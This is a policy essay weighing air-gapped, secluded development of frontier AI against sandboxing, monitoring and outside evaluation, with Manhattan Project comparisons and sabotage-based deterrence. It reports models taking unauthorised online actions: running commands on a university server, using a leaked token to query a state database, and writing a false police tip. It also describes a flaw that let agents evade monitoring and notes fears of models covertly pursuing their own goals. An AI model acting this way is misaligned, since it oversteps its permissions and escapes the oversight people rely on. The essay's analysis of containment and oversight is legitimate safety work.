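OpenAI had not moved to physical separation by mid-November. Its 18 November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, still gives sandboxed environments as the way to contain models during research, and alignment tests and close monitoring as the safeguards once staff start using a model internally.

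### The case for pulling out the cable

Wrong settings contributed to failures at both companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, while a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The same error would not have connected Claude to the internet from behind an air gap. Someone would have had to lay a cable or plug in a modem, which guards and inspectors can look for.

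An air gap also works without monitoring, which can miss incidents or find them late. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April, about three months before a review found them. OpenAI says its monitoring currently catches all attempts to get round its security, but a company can't count the attempts its monitors miss. OpenAI also accepts that stronger models may find unknown weaknesses. Developers have to improve a sandbox as fast as their models improve at hacking, but hacking skill doesn't help a model reach the internet if there is no physical connection. An air gap would also keep remote thieves from reaching the weights.

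OpenAI's Noam Brown has warned that models on air-gapped machines might still find ways to communicate. Dellinger (2026) reports this warning in *OpenAI Researcher Warns Air-Gapped Computers Can Talk Through Heat. Technically, He’s Right*, but argues that there are more practical dangers to deal with first. Dellinger's priorities seem right, because a side channel needs a receiver close by, and an agent that found such a channel would still be far from gaining internet access.

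*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune he doubted the extra security of air-gapping would be worth it, because companies would have to station research teams at data centres around the world. The article also cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who complained in September that outsiders underestimate how hard it is to train and test frontier models in isolation, but called sandboxing a tractable problem.

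How much Adler's objection matters depends on what the air gap encloses. If a company isolates each data centre separately, he is right that the researchers have to go there. Under the SL5 draft's single isolated network, they could keep working from a city office, but not from home. A larger isolated network also gives an AI agent more machines it can reach without crossing the gap.

OpenAI's need for outside connections is a weaker reason to reject an air gap. Logs can leave through a data diode, as long as the receiving system treats every entry as if an attacker had written it. Authentication needs messages in both directions, but the company can run it inside the air-gapped network.

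Sandbox failures are also expensive. The September pause lasted 11 days. If a $30 billion site has a useful life of five years, 11 days of use are worth about $180 million, although a company can use the processors for other work during a pause. One such loss a year might not justify moving hundreds of researchers, but several might, particularly if an escaped agent also did serious damage to someone else.

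A company might also gain too little if it is the only one to isolate its training. If OpenAI air-gapped its training while its competitors stayed connected, its own work would be delayed, and competitors' agents could still attack the same hospitals and websites. OpenAI would prevent the incidents that it would otherwise cause and be held responsible for. But much of the benefit would go to people outside the company, so a company that considers only its own interests will probably choose less isolation than the public would want.

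A partial air gap could be much less disruptive, because a company would need to relocate only a few teams. Several of the worst incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, in which developers deliberately ran models without their usual safeguards. A company could move those tests, and the training of the models that are best at hacking, to a small air-gapped site with its own staff, and leave the rest of its research in sandboxes.

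### When the model goes online

A model's isolation during training ends when the company releases it as an agent that acts on the live internet. OpenAI's case for being strictest before release is reasonable, since models in development may not have finished their safety training and normally lack some of the safeguards that released models have.

From then on, security depends on those safeguards, because no barrier stands between the agent and the websites it visits. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported such a case in August. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Nothing had been misconfigured, and a sandbox strict enough to prevent the incident would also have prevented the test. However, the model was running without its cyber safeguards, so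 the case is weak evidence about how the released version behaves.

Offline practice can reveal some dangerous habits before release. In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. The developer would have seen the same mistake, without harm to anyone, on an accurate copy of the site that recorded every click, but might have missed it on a saved page whose button did nothing.

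Other problems depend on faults that nobody would think to copy into a practice version of a tool. Claude Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server after the university's analysis tool gave it an error. A practice version that always worked would not have prompted this behaviour. Tests of ordinary size can also miss rare problems. If an agent does something harmful once in a million tasks, a test of 100,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, while ten million tasks for customers would produce about ten cases.

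A model that has only acted on copies of websites might also learn that its actions have no consequences. Anthropic thought that Claude wrote the false police tip as example content, not to deceive anyone. One case can't show that offline training would make such confusion more common. A developer could reduce the risk by penalising careless actions on copies as it would on real sites.

Staff often use a new model for their own work before customers get it, so internal use needs protection too. In another of Anthropic's cases, a company researcher was using Mythos 5 when the model took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying. A ban on internet access in evaluations would not have prevented this. Anthropic has therefore also changed its web tools to detect and block unsafe actions. In the company's tests, the new tools blocked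 all the reported cases, but those cases had prompted the changes, so the result is weak evidence of how the tools will handle behaviour that Anthropic has not yet seen.

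## Proposals for a single secluded development site

A company that air-gaps its riskiest work still has competitors that stay online, and it has no military force to defend its site. Some writers therefore want governments to gather the most advanced AI work into one protected programme. They often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in secret during the Second World War. Two American proposals aim to keep the United States ahead of China, while a British one aims to contain dangerous AI systems until they are safe.

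### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the laboratories

In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs* of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that American companies were building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any mental work a person can, with security little better than an ordinary start-up's. He said China could match the results of all their spending by copying one file or learning a few methods.

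He thought the methods needed protection first, because companies were already inventing the techniques for AGI, while the weights that mattered most were still some years away. He estimated that better techniques cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, having a few years of secrets would be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. RAND's estimate is similar, with the computing needed halving every eight months, or falling by a factor of 2.8 a year.

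He most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself. China could run many copies of it to improve its own AI, and the American lead would vanish. He also wanted the lead for safety, because a country one or two years ahead could stop for six months to fix a dangerous system, while a country one month ahead could not.

Aschenbrenner's remedies include air-gapped data centres for training and running models, guarded like the most secure military bases. All researchers would work in SCIFs, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave. Running any code would require approval from more than one person, and the NSA would keep testing the defences by trying to break in. Aschenbrenner thought this needed the government, which can vet people more intrusively than a company can and threaten leakers with prison. An unnamed security expert told him that China could probably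 steal the weights despite an all-out private effort to protect them, if stealing them was its top priority, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10%. Nobody can check that estimate, though it fits RAND's view in 2024 that SL5 was out of reach.

In a later chapter, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the leading companies would more or less voluntarily merge their efforts under government direction. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure location between late 2026 and 2028. The companies might work like defence contractors, without being formally nationalised.

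### The Commission's Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners voted for.

The recommendation contains two specific actions. Congress would let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence orders, which means suppliers must fill these orders before others. The recommendation follows the Manhattan Project in urgency and scale, but it doesn't mention a secret site, an air gap or any other security measure.

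Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who suggested the idea, told Axios (2025) that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also relied on contracts with industry. Asked whether people might lose control of AGI, he agreed that there were risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese. His reply does not address loss of control, because a system nobody can control is no safer if the American government has it.

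### Hogarth's Island

Ian Hogarth, who had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, wanted isolation mainly because of this loss of control. In his April 2023 Financial Times article, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, he described a few private companies racing towards a superintelligent system without democratic oversight or a known way to make it safe.

Hogarth proposed a thought experiment called the Island, a highly secure, air-gapped facility where experts would do all the work on powerful AI systems. Attempts to build them elsewhere would be illegal. Companies could sell a system "off-island" only once it was provably safe, while narrower AI tools would face lighter rules, like those for new medicines. Hogarth was a small shareholder in Anthropic, which would have had to move this work to the Island or stop it, so he was arguing against his own financial interest.

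The Island's main advantage over an air gap adopted by one company alone is its legal monopoly, because competitors could not lawfully stay online. But one country's law would not bind the others, and Hogarth acknowledged that the plan needed extraordinary coordination between governments. The requirement to prove systems safe before selling them is also a problem because, as he wrote, researchers could not yet demonstrate in advance what large models would do. For now, the Island would therefore amount to a ban on selling the most advanced systems.

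Hogarth's real-world precedent was Cern, the European particle physics laboratory, where governments jointly run expensive research without a profit motive. But Cern is a poor precedent for seclusion because its founding convention requires it to publish its results.

### Why the Manhattan Project chose remote places

The Manhattan Project had three main sites, and secrecy was only one reason for their locations. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the project from September 1942, put the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Tennessee Valley Authority's dams could supply large amounts of electricity. The ridges between the valleys would limit the damage if a plant exploded. He had planned to make plutonium there too, but a reactor accident could have endangered the nearby city of Knoxville. He moved that work to Hanford, a thinly populated stretch of the Columbia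 River in Washington State, where the river could cool the reactors and large dams could power them.

Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the bombs, needed much less electricity. Groves wanted a place far from the coasts and borders. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory, already knew the area, and a boys' school there had buildings that the first arrivals could use.

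The secluded scientists and the energy-intensive plants were therefore about a thousand miles apart. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the researchers would also work in one secure place, and the computers could be in another. An AI project on a single campus would be more concentrated than the project it was copying.

### Where Oppenheimer loosened the rules

Groves's rule was that people should know only what their jobs required. At Oak Ridge, young women spent months adjusting dials on machines without knowing that the machines were separating uranium. Most workers learned what they had helped to make when they heard the news of Hiroshima in August 1945.

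According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), the army monitored communication between Los Alamos and the outside world, families arrived under code names, and staff could not discuss their work at the dinner table. But Oppenheimer insisted on more open discussion among the scientists. He held a weekly colloquium, which Groves reluctantly tolerated, where they could hear about problems outside their own groups.

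The physicist Richard Feynman later described a danger that arose without such exchanges. A colleague from Los Alamos visited Oak Ridge and found workers storing uranium in ways that might have started a chain reaction. They didn't know the danger because the army had not told them what the uranium was for. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain, and told him to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety if the staff remained ignorant.

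### What stayed secret and what the spies took

The army could not hide new towns with tens of thousands of residents, but it largely hid their purpose. In June 1943 the wartime Office of Censorship asked newspapers not to mention atomic research. The Cleveland Press still ran an article in March 1944 about a "forbidden city" at Los Alamos that named Oppenheimer, though the reporter could only guess at the work. When the first test bomb lit up the desert in July 1945, the army said an ammunition store had exploded.

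Harry Truman learned the details of the Manhattan Project only after he became president in April 1945. Aschenbrenner writes that neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the project, though a few congressional leaders had learned of it in 1944, when the army needed more money. He writes that a new project should not repeat this secrecy.

Aschenbrenner's best example of successful secrecy predates all of the sites. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. In Germany, Walther Bothe mistakenly concluded that it could not, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner says this doomed the project. Historians disagree, partly because another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, identified impurities as the likely problem in 1941. The secret depended on one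 scientist agreeing not to publish, which did not require an isolated site.

The fence around Los Alamos did not stop two physicists who worked there from passing bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born communist, came with the British team in August 1944, and in June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American who had arrived from Harvard at 18, independently told the Soviets about implosion, the use of explosives to squeeze plutonium until it detonates. Soviet scientists could check one account against the other, and their first bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American one.

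Fuchs and Hall had both worked on implosion, so stricter compartments would probably have made little difference. British officials had cleared Fuchs despite reports of his politics, and he was not arrested until 1950. American investigators identified Hall around the same time but never charged him, and his spying became public only in the 1990s.

The Soviet Union still needed four years to find uranium, build reactors and turn the stolen design into a bomb. Stolen algorithmic insights would leave a thief with similar work to do, but Aschenbrenner compares stolen weights to exact copies of every bomb made at Los Alamos.

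### How far the comparison holds

| Point | Manhattan Project | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Nearly 129,000 at the peak, many of them builders | A few hundred core researchers in Aschenbrenner's plan, plus builders and technicians |
| Other employers | Few offered similar work | Rich companies compete for the same people |
| Scarce input | Uranium, most of which the government could buy up | Chips, which a few suppliers sell to many customers |
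| View from above | No satellites | Anyone can buy images of a building site |
| Product | Weapons for one government | Models that millions of people already use |

An AI project would need fewer researchers than the Manhattan Project, which would make secrecy easier because fewer people would have to know the central secrets. But getting them security clearances would be difficult. AI Frontiers cites a count in which nearly half of the top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and ordinary American clearances can take months or years. The Manhattan Project employed scientists from enemy countries, including the Italian Enrico Fermi and the German-born Hans Bethe. A strict nationality rule would have excluded both of them but admitted Theodore Hall, an American who spied for the Soviet Union.

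The chips make such a project harder to conceal. A government could take over a large part of the supply, but Nvidia's other customers would notice when their orders stopped arriving. The Harris and Harris report for Gladstone AI also warns that a national project would depend on parts from China.

Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the American government ran the atomic bomb project from the start, whereas private companies developed AI. A government that now wanted to hide the work would first have to take it away from companies with investors, customers and thousands of employees. Much of what those people know would remain outside the secluded site. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear comparisons in general are misdirecting AI policy.

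### What a secret AI project could protect

AI Frontiers assumes that a project on this scale would attract China's best spies. The project would be best able to protect weights inside the site. It would keep them in air-gapped buildings modelled on SCIFs, check the hardware for hidden flaws, and treat every employee as a possible risk. Anne Neuberger, who was the NSA's chief risk officer after Edward Snowden leaked its files, described measures such as requiring two people to approve sensitive tasks.

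A secluded site protects a model much less once people outside can use it. Sella Nevo told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers couldn't extract its weights. Cryptographers have learned over decades that a device can use a secret key 100 million times without revealing it, but AI developers have no comparable experience. Researchers have recovered parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. AI Frontiers also counts distillation, in which a rival trains a model to imitate another's answers, as a partial reconstruction of the weights. Distillation actually produces different weights that behave similarly, but that may be all the rival needs.

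A secluded site protects a model best while only the people inside use it. Hogarth's rule would keep untested systems on the Island, but the protection would weaken as soon as a company sold a system elsewhere. Aschenbrenner would guard the data centres that run the models as strictly as those that train them, which would be hard to do while offering the models to the general public.

### Lost staff and lost time

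The policy researcher Dean Ball told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather join a start-up than move to rural North Dakota for a government project. Nevo replied that SL5 would not require this of most staff, because most of a laboratory's work doesn't need direct access to a frontier model's full weights. His reply is convincing for weights but less so for algorithmic insights, which researchers use every day. Aschenbrenner wants to protect both, so he would put all researchers in SCIFs. He thinks life at a secure site "won't be so bad", since the same small circle of people would work and socialise together as they do in San Francisco.

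Recruitment would be easier if the site had a monopoly, as the Island would, because people who wanted to do this research could not lawfully join a competitor in the same country. Some might still move abroad or change fields.

Aschenbrenner accepts that strict security slows research. But he argues that keeping a lead while working at 90% speed is better than working at full speed and having everything stolen. That depends on how much a rival would steal. Suppose American developers advance at a speed of 1 and security prevents all theft. The slowdown is worthwhile if

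share of the lead stolen without security > slowdown ÷ (1 − rival's own speed)

If the rival's own speed is half the American speed and security slows American work by 10%, security leaves the United States with a larger lead only if theft would otherwise erase more than a fifth of that lead. If security slows the work by 40%, theft would have to erase more than four-fifths. These numbers are illustrative, and security that stops only some theft helps less. Aschenbrenner's case is therefore good for measures that cause little delay but much weaker for moving everyone to a desert site.

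He also argues that starting early would cause less delay, because the government will eventually demand strict security and an emergency move would disrupt more work. This argument is persuasive only if his forecast of a government takeover is right.

### One target, one authority and a signal to rivals

A single site gives an enemy one place to bomb and one staff to recruit spies from. Groves's sites were mostly beyond the enemy's reach, although a Japanese balloon bomb hit power lines serving Hanford in March 1945 and briefly shut down its reactors. Oak Ridge and Hanford also supplied material for different kinds of bomb, so losing one would not have ended the project. Aschenbrenner replies that only a state can protect data centres against an outright attack. One site is easier to protect with air defences than twenty, but a government could divide the computers between a few defended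 places and keep a copy of the weights elsewhere.

Putting AGI under one authority also gives that authority great power. Aschenbrenner considers private control worse, because a chief executive with a superintelligent system might be able to overthrow the government. He trusts courts, Congress and the constitution more than any company's board, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. However, courts and Congress can restrain only what they know about, and very few of their members knew about the Manhattan Project.

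The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a way to spread control of AGI more widely, in which a company would develop it and investors around the world, including rival governments, could buy shares. Some classes of share would carry more votes than others, and each country's stake might be capped at, say, 20%. Foreign shareholders would expect to know what they owned, so this arrangement would be hard to combine with a secret national site.

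A crash programme might also provoke the competition it is supposed to win. Secrecy can reveal that such a programme exists. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start work on a bomb. Kuiken answers that the United States should assume China may be further ahead than it looks, without waiting for intelligence to confirm it. A Chinese official could use the same reasoning to justify a Chinese project. Aschenbrenner expects a race in any case. He would offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own projects, though this offer would have to be public even if the site were secret.

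### What governments had done by late 2026

No government had announced a secluded AGI project by late 2026, when the period Aschenbrenner had predicted for one was beginning. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds the forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, and notes that commercial deals and looser export controls were not the security response Aschenbrenner had expected.

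The Genesis Mission, the American programme that officials most often compare to the Manhattan Project, is open. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to apply AI to science. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a government website, says it unites 15 federal agencies with companies, universities and the Energy Department's national laboratories. In July 2026 the department chose 278 projects, involving 342 organisations, from more than 5,000 applications, according to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu.

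In October 2026 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy (ETV Bharat, *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the government's role (Cybernews, *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*). In November the Justice Department set up its own task force to protect American AI from compromise and foreign misuse (Novak, *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*).

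Work on secure buildings for the government's own use has progressed further. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for high-security data centres for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, able to resist the most capable states. In June 2026 Amazon launched a cloud service for companies' classified work (Konkel 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*). A month later, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin 2026) described plans by a cloud company and a defence contractor to run AI computing in data centres accredited as SCIFs.

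The Pentagon also wants companies to train special versions of their models on classified data, which models could previously read but not learn from. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, this would happen in accredited data centres, and company staff with clearance would see the data only in rare cases. These sites would protect the military versions, but companies could keep training their main models on their ordinary computers.

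The Army is offering land for data centres, but not secrecy. In March 2026 it chose private developers to build them at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers* reports that the Fort Bliss complex would draw three gigawatts, more than all 460,000 customers of the local power company combined. The developers would finance, build and run both sites under 50-year leases. They would pay the Army partly in computing power and could sell the rest to commercial customers.

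In November the Army invited proposals for nine bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, and said it would reject any data centre without its own power supply (Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). This requirement deals with the main drawback of military bases, whose power lines are often too small. The Energy Department had already picked four of its own sites for AI data centres in July 2025, one of them at Oak Ridge. Unlike Groves, both departments announced the locations before construction began.

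Hogarth's proposal has had less effect on where companies work. Two months after his essay appeared, the British government made him chair of the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute. The institute tests other organisations' models, and developers can still build them wherever they like.

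## What secrecy does to outside oversight and to trust between states

The UK AI Security Institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access. An air gap keeps out regulators as well as spies, and compartmentalization that hides a method from other engineers also hides it from anyone who might warn that it is dangerous. This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company tests its models carefully.

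### Which secrets security depends on

Secrecy about how a site is guarded and secrecy about what its models can do are separate choices, although a company may make them together. One way to tell them apart is to apply Kerckhoffs's test and consider how much closer an attacker would get to the weights or the building if he knew the secret.

| Information | What an attacker gains | Who outside needs it |
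|---|---|---|
| Guard rotas, camera positions, network layout | Direct help in breaking in | Security auditors |
| Architecture and training methods | The methods themselves | Evaluators, for some safety questions |
| Location and computing capacity | A target | Local authorities, treaty partners |
| What the model can do | A reason to steal it, but no way in | Governments, and the public in outline |
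| Incidents | Possibly a way in, until the company fixes the flaw | Regulators at once, others after the fix |

Security clearly requires secrecy in the first row and often in the second. The case for secrecy is much weaker for test results, because a score doesn't show anyone how to get to the weights. A rival can still learn from a score what is possible, which is a reason to show some results to a government before the public.

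Fist, Khan and colleagues make a similar distinction in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They want companies to publish information about general AI progress, how far they have automated their own research and how they manage the risks, but to withhold some details of new breakthroughs, particularly those that foreign companies lack. They would make only the information about risk management compulsory. They expect that publishing the general science would give away little, because the leading American and Chinese companies probably know most of it already.

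Security sometimes justifies a delay in disclosing an incident. In the summer of 2026, researchers from the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The public learned of it on 22 October, ten weeks after the review ended, and OpenAI said it had fixed its live safeguards by then (CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*). Publishing the flaw in August could have helped an attacker, but a company has little security reason to withhold a flaw it has already fixed.

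### Models that only the company uses

A developer can also keep a whole model secret. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, uses the term "internal deployment" for cases where only the organisation that built a model can use it. The report argues that the most capable models will appear inside companies first, and that some may never be released.

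The argument is that a company might choose not to sell a model that can do its AI researchers' work. These researchers are its scarcest workers, so the model would be very valuable to the company itself. Each improvement could speed up the next and put the leading company further ahead, while selling the model would show competitors what it could do. The SL5 draft's isolated networks could strengthen the incentive to keep the model in-house.

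Stix and colleagues fear that a model covertly pursuing its own goals might help build its successors without anyone noticing, or that a company might gain great power from its models before governments could respond. They acknowledge that outsiders knew little about how companies used models internally, so in 2025 these fears were mainly forecasts.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described one such case. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks showed new kinds of failure that the company's earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. The failures were caught before customers encountered them, but outsiders learned about them only because OpenAI chose to publish.

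Stix and colleagues recommend that companies give selected staff and government agencies a description of a model's capabilities, test results and safeguards before internal use begins. In return, the government could help with electricity and security. An agency can read such a description without receiving the model's weights or a plan of the building.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They may remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted versions for five years. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential reports on internal use. Fist and colleagues explain that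 developers would also have to report critical incidents within 72 hours.

Both measures rely on the company's own reports, so a regulator who doubts a report needs another way to check it. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting its AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself and request access to it, including its source code. This power mainly covers models on the European market, so it may not apply to a model that an American company uses only in the United States.

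### Evaluators inside the building

Companies can also let outsiders in voluntarily, on terms they set. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under an NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigate on site for six days in total. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

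In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's October agreement with METR came fairly close to that, with exceptions such as customer data and model architecture. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, sets out many of the terms.

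| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they may talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
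| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo may not publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

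Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees properly and that none could read OpenAI's Slack. OpenAI replied that there was no standard yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors could ask to speak to other staff, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI also said the programme supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

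Security concerns explain some of these limits. Companies fear that evaluators will take secrets to competitors, and their Slack messages contain many secrets unrelated to any particular test. But physical isolation can make access safer. In the summer review by METR and Redwood, the visitors worked under escort on OpenAI's own devices, which never left the building. This prevented them from taking a model with them, though they could still remember what they read.

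Other limits are harder to justify on security grounds. According to the blog post, none of the four assessments is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An evaluator could check much of this from approval records and logs of paused runs, without seeing the weights or any new training method. Transluce also says nothing about internal-only models, which is a serious gap because outsiders can't test those models themselves.

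### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, says the company had been looking for the source of a leak. A September article had described a design in the model Astra that reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The company suspected them of passing design details to the outside researcher Ryan Greenblatt, partly in disappearing messages. Greenblatt had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack.

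The researchers deny breaking any rules. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation, wrote that the company told him verbally it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. He noted that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). A letter from the three to OpenAI's safety bodies says Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them (Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

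OpenAI answered on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It said the decisions were unrelated to raising safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising them. It also agreed with the letter that the whole industry should commit to keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

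OpenAI's statement doesn't describe the evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both may be partly true. A design that hides a model's reasoning can be both a trade secret and a safety problem, and a researcher can hardly explain the danger to an outsider without describing the design. To keep the design secret and still hear such warnings, a company needs to name outsiders who may receive them. California's law protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general or a federal authority, but it doesn't cover conversations with an independent researcher.

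Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. Less than six weeks later, METR was one of the four assessors, but its task was narrower than it had proposed. All three former employees called the new terms a retreat from Altman's promise. Whichever side is right, the dismissals may affect other staff, because an employee who doesn't know which conversation broke the rules has good reason to say less to any evaluator.

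### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival state has no employees to interview and cannot rely on a company's promises. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that such a state would sabotage another state's attempt to build superintelligence before it succeeded. If the builder lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, its rivals would be at its mercy. They argue that the threat of sabotage would deter every state from making a serious attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other.

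A state trying to sabotage an AI project could begin with spying and covert interference, such as having an insider alter training data so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, the state could openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling or power systems, then use missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

For this threat to work, the rival has to find the project in time and be able to damage it:

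chance of stopping the project = chance of noticing it in time × chance that sabotage works

If a project to build superintelligence has a 90% chance of being discovered, and an attack on it has an 80% chance of working, the state building it has a 72% chance of losing its investment. If the state hides the project and cuts the chance of discovery to 30%, the risk falls to 24%. If it also hardens the site so that only 30% of attacks work, the risk falls to 9%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a state that wanted to escape the threat would hide and harden its data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise states that stability requires each side to have enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage.

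Hendrycks and colleagues reply that building data centres underground to escape attack is impractical. They estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data centre and could cost several hundred billion dollars. Cooling and later expansion would be difficult, and rivals could sabotage the site while it was being built. They also want states to agree not to fortify data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences, and to build large sites far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

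The 1972 treaty is a mixed precedent, because the United States withdrew from it thirty years later. Data centres also face other threats. The UAE is considering mountain sites because of Iranian drones, and a rival can't easily tell such protection from an attempt to escape deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want model weights strongly protected against terrorists. In RAND's terms, their plan needs security that stops criminal groups but not the intelligence services of major powers, and owners have little reason to limit their security to that level.

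*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a more serious objection. It argues that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Successful SL5 measures would have this effect, because they would prevent covert sabotage, after which a crisis can still subside. A rival would then have to choose between bombing a data centre and doing nothing.

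Secrecy also makes mistaken attacks more likely. Suppose ignoring a dangerous project would harm a rival five times as much as attacking a site would. The rival would then do better on average by attacking any site with more than a 20% chance of being dangerous. If one in four secret sites were dangerous and the rival couldn't tell them apart, it would have a reason to attack them all. The owners of the harmless sites would be safer if they could prove what they were doing.

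Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to open their data centres to some form of inspection, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules. A state could use the same inspection to choose targets. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this risk in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They suggest protecting data centres through deterrence and shielding. But Hendrycks and colleagues want states to renounce fortifications such as shielding against missiles, so a treaty would have to settle how much protection each side may build.

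### Inspections that leave some secrets covered

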